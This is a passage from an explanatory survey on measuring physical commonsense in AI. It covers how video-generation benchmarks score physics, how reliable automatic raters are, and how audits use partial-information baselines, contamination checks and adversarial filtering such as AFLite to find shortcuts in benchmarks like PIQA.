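For the first version of the VideoPhy dataset, Bansal, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write prompts about solids and fluids interacting, such as rain splashing on a pond, and kept 688 of them. Twelve generators each made one video for every prompt in the test half. Three workers per video then judged, yes or no, whether it matched the prompt and whether it followed everyday physics.

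Raters often judge that a video matches its prompt but gets the physics wrong. They found that Luma's Dream Machine matched the prompt in 61.9% of its videos but got the physics right in only 21.8%. In one of its videos, a knife cuts a loaf of bread and part of the loaf suddenly changes shape.

VideoPhy's workers could see the prompt while judging the physics, so a poor match between video and prompt might have influenced their answers. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) made prompt matching and physics separate rating tasks, and left the prompt out of the physics task. It also switched to prompts about 197 actions, from playing tennis to bending something until it breaks.

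| | VideoPhy | VideoPhy-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 688 | 3,940 |
| Qualified raters | 14 | 12 |
| Raters per test video | 3 | 3 |
| Scale | Yes or no | 1 to 5 |
| Agreement between raters | 75% on the prompt, 70% on physics | 75–80% |
| Best joint score | 39.6% (CogVideoX-5B) | 32.6% (Wan2.1-14B) |

The joint score is the share of videos that both match their prompt and follow physical commonsense, which in VideoPhy-2 means an average rating of at least 4 on each, after rounding. A physics score alone would favour generators that avoid movement, because VideoPhy's videos tended to get worse ratings the more motion they contained. Scoring physics only on the videos that match their prompts would be no better, because a generator that followed one prompt in a thousand and got the physics right in that one video would score 100%. The joint score doesn't show whether a video failed on physics,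 on matching its prompt, or on both, so builders should publish the two separate scores as well.

CogVideoX-5B scored 39.6% on VideoPhy and 25.0% on VideoPhy-2, so the lower scores on VideoPhy-2 reflect a harder test rather than worse generators. VideoPhy-2 also has a hard subset, which consists of the 60 actions on which CogVideoX-5B had failed every time. Wan2.1-14B scored 21.9% on this subset, while CogVideoX-5B's score of zero was guaranteed by how the actions were chosen.

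The 70% agreement on physics is weaker than it looks. On average, about 31% of each generator's VideoPhy videos passed the physics question. Two raters who said yes at random at that rate would still agree more than half the time:

$$0.31^2 + 0.69^2 \approx 0.57$$

Bansal and colleagues put the disagreement down to raters' different tolerance for flaws, and expect it to shrink as the videos improve.

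VideoPhy-2's raters also checked each video against specific rules, such as that a tennis ball should fall in a curve. They marked rules based on conservation of mass or momentum as broken about 40% of the time, compared with less than 20% for rules based on reflection and buoyancy. Generators may be better at reflections, or people may notice a vanishing ball more easily than a slightly wrong reflection. On IntPhys 2, where the right answers are known, the majority vote was wrong for 4% to 8% of videos. Builders can't calculate that error rate for generated videos, but they could estimate it by mixing in clips with known faults.

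### Training or prompting an automatic rater

Rating seven generators for VideoPhy-2 cost $2,600, and every new generator needs new ratings. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained an automatic rater, VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, on about 50,000 human judgements. On videos made from new prompts, its physics scores correlated with people's at 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no such training, the correlation was 0.11.

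Accuracy alone would have been misleading. The automatic rater from the first VideoPhy matched people's joint verdicts on 75.6% of VideoPhy-2, but its F1 score, which measures how well a rater picks out the good videos, was only 2.6 out of 100. Most of the videos were bad, and the rater evidently matched people so often by labelling nearly every video bad.

AutoEval has had mixed results on other people's videos. Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 195 videos by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1 for *Physics Question Scene Graph*, and AutoEval's correlation with the overall ratings was 0.35. Sanli, Tezcan and colleagues (2025) tested it for *PhysVidBench* on 120 videos by four other generators or versions and found correlations from −0.18 to 0.23. Part of that drop may come from the task, since the *PhysVidBench* participants answered questions about particular events instead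 of rating the physics. Even so, anyone using an automatic rater on a new generator should first check it against some new human ratings.

Pothiraj and colleagues broke the judgement into smaller questions. In one prompt, a grabber drops a ball onto a pillow. A language model writes questions about the objects (is there a pillow?), the actions (does the grabber let go?) and the physics (does the pillow dent?). If the grabber never lets go, the question about the dent counts as failed.

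When GPT-5.5 answered the questions, the scores had a correlation of 0.48 with people's overall ratings. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a score from 1 to 5 gave a correlation of 0.38. When people answered the questions, the correlation rose to 0.80, so the weak point is the model that watches the video. GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 88.4% of the object questions but only 64.6% of the physics ones. It missed fast actions and tended to say yes. In one video, smoke shoots sideways out of a burning piece of paper, but GPT-5.5 described it as rising with a slight drift.

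Evaluators can ask the rater to be more careful. For example, *SemComp-Bench* (2026) prompts the rater to report any violation, however brief or small. This may reduce carelessness, but it doesn't help with events that fall between the frames the model receives.

Sora 2 scored 69% on Pothiraj and colleagues' physics questions, Veo 3 scored 68%, and Wan 2.1 and Cosmos 2.5 both scored 46%. The tendency to say yes probably inflates all four scores, so the gap between the top two models and the bottom two is more informative than any single score. Some of that gap comes from models not following the prompt, because a missing object or action also lowers the physics score.

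### Asking questions about a caption

PhysVidBench keeps watching and judging apart. Its 383 basic prompts come from PIQA's correct answers. One describes squeezing an empty plastic bottle, placing its mouth over an egg yolk and letting go, so that the bottle sucks up the yolk. The evaluation has three steps:

1. A language model writes yes-or-no questions about what should happen, and people review them. There are 4,123 in all.
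2. A captioning model describes the generated video eight times, once in general and once for each of seven topics, such as spatial relations or force and motion.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers the questions from the captions, without seeing the video. One caption that supports a yes is enough.

Anyone can read the captions to see why a video failed. Fifteen people watched 120 of the videos and answered the same questions. Their answers correlated with the automatic ones at 0.45 to 0.69 across the four generators. For the best model given the videos directly, the correlation was 0.21 to 0.47, and two other such models answered yes to almost every question.

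The right answer to every question is yes, so a lenient judge could have given bad videos good scores. Sanli and colleagues tested for this by pairing the questions with the wrong videos, and the share of yes answers fell from about 34% to 4%. The 12 generators included the original Sora and Veo 2, and the best scored 36.2%. None scored above 24% on questions about timing and the order of events.

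Captions are poor at recording how something moves. The captions for the 120 videos mentioned 98.5% of the events, but a caption can mention a flame without saying that it flickers in an impossible way. Sanli and colleagues advise against using the method to judge the shape of waves, the motion of flames or turbulent mixing. The questions also ask only whether the expected effects occur, so a video could get full marks even if the bowl sank through the table while the yolk went into the bottle.

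Developers can use such a rater to improve videos as well as score them. Sanli and colleagues rewrote prompts to address the questions a video had failed, which raised CogVideoX-2B's score from 21.6% to 32.7% on 100 prompts. The same evaluator found the faults and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from videos that suit the evaluator. Internò and colleagues used automatic raters, including one based on surprise scores, to choose the best of 16 videos, but avoided this problem by scoring the chosen videos against film of the real event.

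### Comparing the video with a real recording

That film came from Physics-IQ, a dataset that Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*. They filmed 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice from each of three angles. A generator gets a short description and either the first three seconds of film or only the last frame of that clip, and must produce the next five seconds.

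A program marks the pixels where something moves in the real video and in the generated one. It then divides the area that the two have in common by the total area that either covers:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{generated}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{generated}}|}$$

Three of the four measures are versions of this overlap. The fourth is the mean squared difference between pixels, which also detects events such as an object changing colour. The table compares two real takes of the same scenes with the output of VideoPoet, the best of the eight original entries.

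| Measure | Two real takes | VideoPoet |
|---|---|---|
| Where things move | 0.678 | 0.204 |
| Where and when they move | 0.535 | 0.164 |
| Where and how much they move | 0.577 | 0.137 |
| Difference between pixels (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The final score combines the measures and sets the match between two real takes at 100%. VideoPoet scored 29.5%, and the original Sora scored lowest, at 10.0%.

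Sora's videos were nevertheless the hardest for Gemini 1.5 Pro to tell from real ones. When it had to pick the generated video out of a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and 77.3% for VideoPoet. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, although eight entries are too few to rule one out. Sora also lost points for cutting to a different view, which is not a physics error. Runway Gen 3's video of a burning match going into water is a better example of a realistic video that shows an impossible event. Every frame looks real, but a candle appears from nowhere and lights up.

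To check the measures against human judgement, five doctoral students in computer science compared pairs of slightly blurred videos from 25 of the scenes. They found the real video more plausible than the generated one in 197 of 200 comparisons. When both videos were generated, they preferred the one from the higher-scoring entry in 67 of 100.

| Pair, higher score first | Scores (%) | Students' choices |
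|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (several frames) and Sora | 29.5 and 10.0 | 19–6 |
| Lumiere (several frames) and Pika 1.0 | 23.0 and 13.0 | 16–9 |
| Runway Gen 3 and Stable Video Diffusion | 22.8 and 14.8 | 22–3 |
| VideoPoet (one frame) and Lumiere (one frame) | 20.3 and 19.0 | 10–15 |

The study is small, but it suggests that a gap of eight points or more means something and a gap of one point doesn't.

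A real recording also shows only one way the scene could have unfolded. Two takes of the same scene overlap by only 0.678. Counting that overlap as a score of 100% allows for typical variation, but a generator whose dominoes fall correctly half a second late still loses points. Checking the end state allows for more variation. For its lever scenes, *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the lever finishes in the position that the weights imply.

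Some of the lost points came from flaws in the dataset. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59 of the recordings. One prompt described a ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't specify the ball's speed, and in one generated video it stopped before reaching the duck. The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and scored each video separately.

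These changes reordered the six newer generators that Rädsch and colleagues tested. Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because the new prompts kept its camera still. The new scoring formula did not affect the order. Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so evaluators should record the test date for any generator that runs on a company's servers.

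By September 2026, the model described in *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) had the top score, 45.5%, on the revised test for generators that start from one image. It led a comparison of 17 models. The prompts and the formula have changed since VideoPoet scored 29.5%, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure progress.

### Changing one physical condition

A generator might make nearly the same convincing video of a car braking whether the prompt asks for gentle or hard braking. A rater who saw only one of the videos would have no reason to mark it down. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 319 pairs of prompts for *What-If World* that differ in one physical condition, such as how hard a car accelerates or how slippery the road is. Both prompts in a pair start from the same real frame of a driving scene or a robot arm, and neither reveals the result.

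Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the videos. It first checks each one separately for the right action, plausible physics and a stable scene. It then checks whether the two videos in a pair show different actions, diverge in a physically plausible way, keep the same background and end with the right difference. The table lists the four best generators and the best of the four open generators.

| Generator | Single videos (%) | Pairs, average of four checks (%) | Pairs, right difference at the end (%) |
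|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B | 50.8 | 32.9 | 14.7 |

No generator scored above 52% on the paired measure, and Seedance 2.0, which was best on single videos, came third. The paired measure is easier to score well on than paired accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only when both members are right. A generator that made the same video twice would pass the background check and fail the other three checks, scoring 25%. The open generators average 27.8%, which is barely higher.

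Failures that can't be seen in a single video are less common than these figures suggest. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every separate check, the pair failed on physics 13.1% of the time and on the final difference 8.3% of the time (about 26 cases). Far more often, at least one video had a visible fault, such as not showing the requested action. The hidden failures still matter to anyone who uses a generator to plan, because when two convincing videos end the same way, nothing in either one shows that the generator failed to account for the change.

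Results depended heavily on the condition. Pairs that differed in force ended with the right difference 40.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% for surface friction and 7.4% for an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that generators respond to what is visible, since a light object and a heavy one can look the same in the first frame. Errors by the judge may also have contributed. It agreed with people on 82.3% of decisions, close to the 84.0% agreement between people, but it could be less accurate than this average on small differences, which people may miss too.

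Measuring the videos would help settle this, because a program that tracks a car can detect a difference in stopping distance that a viewer would overlook. *PVBench* (2026) scores about 7,200 generated videos using measurements of individual objects, and checks its automatic evaluators against the average rating of ten people per sample.

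## Finding out whether a model can score without the physical inference

In PIQA's pillow item, "blow into a tin can" is an odd phrase in almost any context, so a model could reject it without working out what would be comfortable under a head. Researchers call this a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the inference the item is meant to test.

Researchers look for shortcuts by removing information the inference depends on, such as the question or the video, and measuring how much of the score remains. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 115 video benchmarks, including the sources of the basketball and coffee examples below.

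| Shortcut | Example | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer reads more naturally | "Blow into a trash bag" is a likelier phrase than "blow into a tin can" | Score the answers without the question |
| The wording gives the answer away | Four of five comments on a basketball shot mention "the player" and give a reason, while the right one mentions "the participant" and gives none | Show a strong model only the answers, or train a model on them |
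| Similar items repeat | Two items ask what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, with the same options and the same answer | Copy the answer of the most similar earlier question |
| One frame is enough | The question is whether a player could have used another ball, and a second ball is lying on the floor | Show a single frame, or the frames in random order |
| The item was in the training data | A how-to page behind a PIQA item is also in the model's training text | Search the training text for the item's wording, then compare scores on matched and unmatched items |

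The basketball item comes from ExAct, a benchmark of expert comments on physical skills. It has an annotation artefact, a pattern left in the items by the people or programs that wrote them. Claude Opus 5 saw only the five answers to each of 300 ExAct items and picked the right one 240 times, whereas guessing would average 60.

### Hiding the question from Gopher

The answer-only baseline is the accuracy a model reaches when it sees the answers but not the question. Hoffmann and colleagues measured it in 2021 for Gopher and five smaller models, using the average log-probability per token. If PIQA's answers contained no clues, every model would score about 50%.

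| Parameters | Answers only (%) | With the question (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 60.2 | 62.6 | 2.4 |
| 117 million | 62.1 | 65.5 | 3.4 |
| 417 million | 65.9 | 70.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 68.4 | 74.4 | 6.0 |
| 7.1 billion | 70.0 | 77.4 | 7.4 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 73.2 | 80.5 | 7.3 |

Gopher scored 73.2% on PIQA when it was shown the answers without the goals, and always choosing the longer answer could not have produced that score. Scores rose with model size both with and without the goals, so a higher PIQA score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at relating an answer to a goal. The gap between the two scores is better evidence of that ability, and it stopped growing at 7.1 billion parameters, about one-fortieth of Gopher's size.

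The result was very different on WinoGrande, in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to. Gopher scored 71.1% with the full text and 50.8% on the answer-only baseline, so almost all of its accuracy above chance depended on the context.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that evaluators either report this gap or use a scoring rule called pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises an answer's probability:

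$$\text{PMI}(a, q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)} = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a)$$

In the invented pillow example from earlier, the tin can answer had a log-probability of −10.0 given the question, and the bin bag answer had −18.0. Suppose that without the question the figures are −10.5 and −21.0. The question raises the tin can's log-probability by 0.5 and the bin bag's by 3.0, so the bin bag scores higher, even though it is the less probable answer both with and without the question.

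This rule tends to give lower scores because it removes any advantage an answer has before the model sees the question. That is fair if the advantage comes from smooth wording, but if the answer is more probable because it makes physical sense, the rule removes part of what the dataset was meant to measure.

### Physical knowledge in the answers

PIQA's answers describe things people do with objects, and a reader who doesn't know the purpose of an action can sometimes still tell that it won't work. For example, putting a solid seal over the end of a vacuum cleaner and turning it on is rarely useful. A model that chooses the hair net instead may be using the fact that a vacuum cleaner has to draw in air. If so, some of Gopher's 73.2% reflects real physical knowledge, and the 7.3-point gap understates that knowledge.

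Other items support this defence less. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) includes one about filtering water on a camping trip. The wrong answer is a filtration system like a Brita pitcher, and the right one says that coffee filters are cheap and effective "when outdoors". Both would filter water, but the right answer also repeats part of the hidden goal, which could make it look more complete to a model that sees only the answers.

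Branco and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on PIQA with parts of the items missing. It scored 79.5% with the full items, 73.5% with only the two answers and 49.5% with only the goal. A second model, COMET(BART), which had extra training on a database of commonsense facts, scored 79.4% with the full items and 72.4% with only the answers. Seeing only the answers helped much less on CommonsenseQA, where RoBERTa-Large fell from 73.8% to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

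They considered the possibility that PIQA's answers can be judged by common sense alone. They rejected it because that would require one answer in each pair to be blatantly nonsensical, which they say is not the case. This sets the bar too high. If a model could rule out the wrong answer in 47% of items and guessed on the rest, it would already score

$$0.47 + \frac{0.53}{2} \approx 0.735$$

which is RoBERTa's answer-only score. So nonsensical answers in fewer than half the items would be enough. Branco and colleagues also searched for simple artefacts, such as individual words that tend to appear in right answers, and found none strong enough to explain the result. That is what one would expect if the models were using physical knowledge, but also if the artefacts were too subtle for the search.

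Training on PIQA probably raised RoBERTa's score by teaching it the crowd workers' habits. The 417-million-parameter relative of Gopher, which is slightly larger than RoBERTa-Large and was not trained on PIQA's items, scored 65.9% from the answers alone. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways.

A builder who wants to separate knowledge from artefacts could try three things:

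- Ask people to choose between the answers with the goal hidden, and to explain their choice. If they can point to a physical reason, the answers do carry physical content. If people can only guess but the model does well, an artefact is more likely.
- Have new writers express the same physical mistakes in different words. The answer-only score should fall if it came from the wording and stay about the same if it came from the content.
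- Change the goal so that the other answer becomes right. If the goal is to stop a vacuum cleaner from sucking anything up, the solid seal is the better choice. A model that still picks the hair net isn't using the goal.

Branco and colleagues tested models with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. In one school science question, changing "ability" to "capacity" in a wrong option was enough to change the answer. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 30.6% on PIQA and from 73.8% to 53.6% on CommonsenseQA. The PIQA score can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because TextFooler searches for changes that cause errors.

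Branco and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model relied on shortcuts. This evidence is weaker than it looks for PIQA, because many of its answer pairs differ by only a word or two, so replacing a single word can change which answer is right. They set a high threshold for how similar the new words had to be, but they didn't have people check whether the altered PIQA items still had the same answers.

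### Test items in the training data

A model's training data may also contain the test items or the text they were based on, which is called contamination. Researchers usually look for it by searching the training text for long runs of words from the items. Branco and colleagues searched collections that included Wikipedia, news articles and web pages for eight-word runs from PIQA, and found matches for 13.2% of the development items.

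| PIQA development items | RoBERTa-Large (%) | COMET(BART) (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With a match | 83.5 | 81.9 |
| Without a match | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| All | 79.5 | 79.4 |

RoBERTa scored 4.6 points higher on the matched items. With only about 243 of them, the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could be due to chance. Even if the whole difference came from contamination, removing the matched items would lower the overall score by just 0.6 points, so contamination of this kind can't explain an answer-only score of 73.5%.

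OpenAI's researchers did a similar analysis for their 2020 GPT-3 paper. According to Branco and colleagues, that analysis flagged 29% of PIQA as contaminated, but removing the flagged items lowered performance by only 3%, regardless of model size. Memorisation should have helped larger models more, because they can memorise more. The OpenAI researchers therefore suspected that the flagged items contained statistical cues, although Branco and colleagues point out that OpenAI gave no direct evidence for this.

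Gopher's developers removed training documents that overlapped substantially with the test datasets, including PIQA. Gopher still scored 73.2% from the answers alone, which is further evidence that copied items are not the main cause of such scores.

All of this concerns models from 2021 or earlier. Hoffmann et al. and Branco et al. both used PIQA's development split because the test answers are private. Anyone can download the development answers, so they may well be in the training data of newer models. When a company keeps that data secret, outsiders can't check, so a recent PIQA score of 95% or 96% is hard to interpret without an answer-only score from the same model.

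The newer evidence is indirect. Song and colleagues measured how surprising the least predictable fifth of each question's tokens was to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Familiar text should be less surprising. Across 110 video benchmarks, models tended to do better without the video when the questions were less surprising (rank correlation −0.38 between surprise and score). This could mean that models had seen the questions, but plainly worded questions may also be easier to guess.

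They also searched for the questions in Dolma, a large text collection published in 2024. A match proves even less here. All the sampled questions from ReactHuman have exact matches in Dolma, but the benchmark was released in 2026, so the matches can't be leaked test items and the wording must be generic or borrowed. IntPhys 2 had no matches. Models that answered ReactHuman's questions without the video scored slightly below chance.

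### An audit of 115 video benchmarks

Song and colleagues sampled up to about 300 questions from most of the benchmarks, all multiple-choice, in English and answerable without sound. They then tested the questions with "attackers", which are models or simple programs that receive only part of the information they should need to answer. There are five levels of access, and each level includes the attackers from the levels before it.

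| Level | What the new attackers receive | Benchmarks that broke here | Spatial and physical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | The answer options | 17 | 4 |
| Text | The question and options | 13 | 1 |
| Pool | Other items and their answers as well | 5 | 2 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 | 2 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 | 4 |
| Did not break | | 38 | 7 |
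| Total | | 115 | 20 |

The exploitability of a benchmark at a given level is the accuracy of the best attacker minus chance accuracy:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{a} \text{acc}(a) - c$$

Here acc(*a*) is the accuracy of attacker *a*, and *c* is chance accuracy. A benchmark breaks at the first level where the best attacker comes within five percentage points of a reference model that sees the video:

$$\varepsilon \geq s^{*} - c - 0.05$$

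where *s*\* is the reference model's accuracy. Five points is roughly the margin of error for a score on 300 items.

The same arithmetic works for Gopher on PIQA if Gopher without the question is the only attacker and Gopher with the question is the reference. Gopher scores 80.5% with the question and 73.2% without it. Chance is 50%, so the full score is 30.5 points above chance and exploitability is 23.2 points, which leaves 7.3 points that the answers alone don't account for. With a tolerance of five points, PIQA counts as broken if exploitability is at least 25.5 points, and it falls just short of that. With a tolerance of eight points, the threshold would be 22.5 and PIQA would be broken. Because the label depends on the tolerance, the 7.3-point gap is more informative.

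Gopher is both the reference and the attacker in this calculation, whereas Song and colleagues define the reference as a model outside the set of attackers. In practice, their reference, Gemini 3.5 Flash shown 32 frames, is also an attacker at several levels. Claude Opus 5 is only an attacker. A strong attacker can therefore break a benchmark partly because the reference is weaker. When they made Claude the reference instead, the number of unbroken benchmarks rose from 38 to 48, and the number that broke before any attacker saw a frame or caption fell from 35 to 31.

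Those 35 include MMR-V. In one of its items, the model has to choose a suitable title for a video from eleven options. Ten are generic phrases such as "Navigating Social Standards", and the correct one names the television series *Black Mirror*. Gemini and Claude both picked the correct title without seeing the video.

An attacker broke about 34% of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026 without seeing any frames, compared with 19% of older ones. Song and colleagues suggest this is because builders now use language models to write or polish questions, which can make the answers easier to recover from the text.

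Captions were often enough to answer questions that seem to need the video. One item in NExT-QA asks why a blade stopped moving. Three of the five options give a baby, a lady or a girl as the cause. The captions describe a man with a small drone but no baby, lady or girl, which leaves "the man stopped it" and "no battery". Claude correctly chose the man, although knowing who was present gives very little information about what stops a blade.

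Many models also did nearly as well when the frames were shuffled. Across 51 benchmarks, accuracy on shuffled frames was a median 96% of accuracy on the full video. In one MVBench item, the model must predict what a person will do next, and Gemini still chose correctly from shuffled frames. The 96% somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes the points a model would get by guessing. On a two-choice benchmark where the full-video score is 57%, guessing would score 50%, which is 88% of the full-video score. Subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before comparing them would give a fairer figure.

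Repeated questions reduce how much a benchmark can show, even when no attacker exploits them. Near-duplicate questions make up at least half the items in 63 of the benchmarks. To estimate how many different items a sample really contains, Song and colleagues multiplied the similarity of each pair of videos by the similarity of their questions, and put the results in a matrix *K*. The effective number of items is

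$$\text{VS}(K) = \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k \log \lambda_k\right)$$

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n* and *n* is the number of items. If all 200 items in a sample were identical, the result would be 1, and if they had nothing in common, it would be 200. The median benchmark had 32.

IntPhys 2 had an effective size of only 5, partly by design, because it repeats the same question for closely matched videos with different answers. Copying an earlier answer helps little there, so a low effective size isn't always a flaw. Duplication between benchmarks is harder to defend. PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI share 191 questions and give nearly identical scores, so a good result on both is hardly better evidence than a good result on one.

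### What the audit found for spatial and physical benchmarks

Of the 20 benchmarks that mainly test spatial and physical reasoning, seven broke when attackers saw no frames, and seven survived every level of attack. Four broke only when attackers received shuffled frames or a short part of the video. Song and colleagues argue that these four needn't count as broken, because a question about where a chair stands doesn't depend on the order of the frames. In a recount without the order tests, 11 of the 20 survived. Leaving out these tests is reasonable for static scenes but too lenient for benchmarks about falling or colliding objects, where the order of events matters.

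ContPhy, which simulates scenes of liquids and soft objects, shows why several tests are useful. Accuracy was 33% without the video, 34% with captions, 47% with one frame and 56% with 32 frames. A single frame therefore provided more than half of the improvement gained with 32 frames. An auditor who tried only captions would have missed this and concluded that the questions need the video.

The result for IntPhys 2 is misleading in the opposite direction. The audit counts the benchmark as broken at the frame level, although the best attacker scored only about 52%, where guessing gets 50%. That was enough because Gemini, the reference model, scored just 57% with 32 frames. The low threshold reflects the reference model's inability to do the task, since the attackers hadn't found a useful shortcut. If GPT-6 Astra's reported score of 77.4% were the reference, the threshold would be about 72%,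 far above what these attackers managed. Anyone who calls a benchmark broken should therefore check how far the reference is above chance.

Song and colleagues also assembled 840 of the hardest items that their attackers had failed to solve. GPT-6 Astra, which could use tools to extract and enlarge frames, scored 79.3% with the video and 18.7% without it. Its low score without the video is partly due to how they chose the items, but its high score with the video shows that a current model can do well when the known shortcuts are gone. On the spatial and physical items, it scored 80.4%, compared with 56.0% for human volunteers. Since people got nearly half of these items wrong, many of the items probably test careful viewing more than anything people take for granted about objects.

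## Removing shortcuts: filtering, minimal pairs and checked explanations

Song and colleagues selected their 840 questions partly by discarding candidates that a model could answer from too little information. PIQA did something similar for text, using AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) developed for *WinoGrande*, a dataset of questions about what a pronoun refers to.

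### Dropping what a simple classifier can predict

AFLite removes items whose answers a very simple program can predict after seeing other items from the same dataset. Nobody has to know in advance what the giveaway is. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every other item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text.
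2. Train many linear classifiers, each on a different random subset of the embeddings. A linear classifier chooses an answer from a weighted sum of the numbers.
3. Have each classifier predict the answers to the items outside its own subset.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to *k* of them, provided they reach a threshold *τ*. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items, and stop when a round removes fewer than *k* or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

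The score for item *i* is

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}$$

For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained 64 classifiers per round on 10,000 items each, with *k* = 500 and *τ* = 0.75. This left 12,282 of about 47,000 items. For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues used 5,000 items to fine-tune BERT-Large, which then produced the embeddings.

The invented example below has six items, with *k* = 2 and *τ* = 0.75. In each round, six classifiers train on two items each and predict the rest.

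| Goal | Right answer | Wrong answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a camera lens | Wipe it gently with a soft cloth | Wipe it with sandpaper | 4/4 | |
| Peel a boiled egg | Roll it gently to crack the shell | Roll it in flour | 4/4 | |
| Dust a lampshade | Brush it gently with a paintbrush | Brush it with a wet mop | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Carry soup | Use a bowl | Use a sieve | 3/4 | 3/3 |
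| Open a tight jar | Run hot water over the lid | Run hot water over the base | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| Hold a door open | Wedge a folded towel under it | Wedge an ice cube under it | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Three right answers contain "gently", and the classifiers learn to use that word as a cue. In the first round, AFLite removes the lens and egg items. The classifiers then have no other "gently" item from which to learn the cue for the lampshade item, so its score falls and it stays. In the second round, only the soup item reaches the threshold. AFLite removes it and stops, because one item is fewer than *k*.

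Shortcuts can be harder to spot than a repeated word. In one WinoGrande item that AFLite removed, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A classifier can match the positive word "exciting" with the toy the monkey likes. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with a filter based on individual words. They measured the distance between the embeddings of items where the first option was correct and those where the second was correct. The word filter reduced this distance from 2.53 to 2.42, while AFLite reduced it to 0.12.

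### What filtering costs

The soup item was a valid test of whether a system has learned that a sieve leaks, but AFLite removed it because the embeddings already contained that knowledge. The algorithm can't distinguish items that are easy because of an artefact from items that are easy because the model has learned the relevant fact.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this problem in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They applied AFLite to SNLI, in which a system decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%.

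| | Full SNLI (%) | Filtered SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The filter removed much of the shortcut, but the model still scored 48.5% without the first sentence, well above guessing. People's scores also fell by ten points, so the remaining items are harder or less clear to them too. A lower model score therefore doesn't show by itself that the filtered dataset is a better test, or that it better predicts performance on other tasks.

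Doubtful items are a particular risk. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite on the evaluation items of four datasets with 18 different models supplying the embeddings. The surviving items included a disproportionate number on which annotators had disagreed. This makes sense, since an item with a wrong answer key is hard to predict and so tends to pass the filter. (It doesn't always happen. In an artificial dataset of coloured points, Le Bras and colleagues found that AFLite removed most of the mislabelled ones.)

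Phang and colleagues also found that the choice of filter model affected which models ranked highest. On MNLI, a dataset like SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and the scores were so close that a few items could change the ranking. Filtering also lowered scores the most for models built on the same base model as the filter. This is consistent with the results on PIQA, where BERT came last, behind GPT, even though it beat GPT on most other benchmarks of the time. Anyone building a dataset to compare models should therefore filter with a model that is not in the comparison, or with several models.

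Filters also go out of date. Gopher scored 73.2% from PIQA's answers alone, even though AFLite had already removed the examples that were too easy for BERT-Large. The filter, built on a model with 340 million parameters, had missed whatever artefacts or physical knowledge Gopher was using.

Stronger filters need care as well. To build their pool of questions, Song and colleagues removed a question if Qwen3-VL-8B answered it from the text, the options or a single frame, or if the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B answered it from 32 frames in or out of order. This removed 76% of the distinct questions. But five independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer just as often:

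$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$$

The five attempts weren't independent, since related models tend to make the same choices, and the number of options varied. Still, the filter must have removed many sound questions because of a lucky guess. It removed others because a small model processed the frames in order and answered correctly, which isn't a shortcut. AFLite is less affected by luck because it bases each item's score on many predictions, about 50 in WinoGrande's first round.

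### Minimal pairs and paired accuracy

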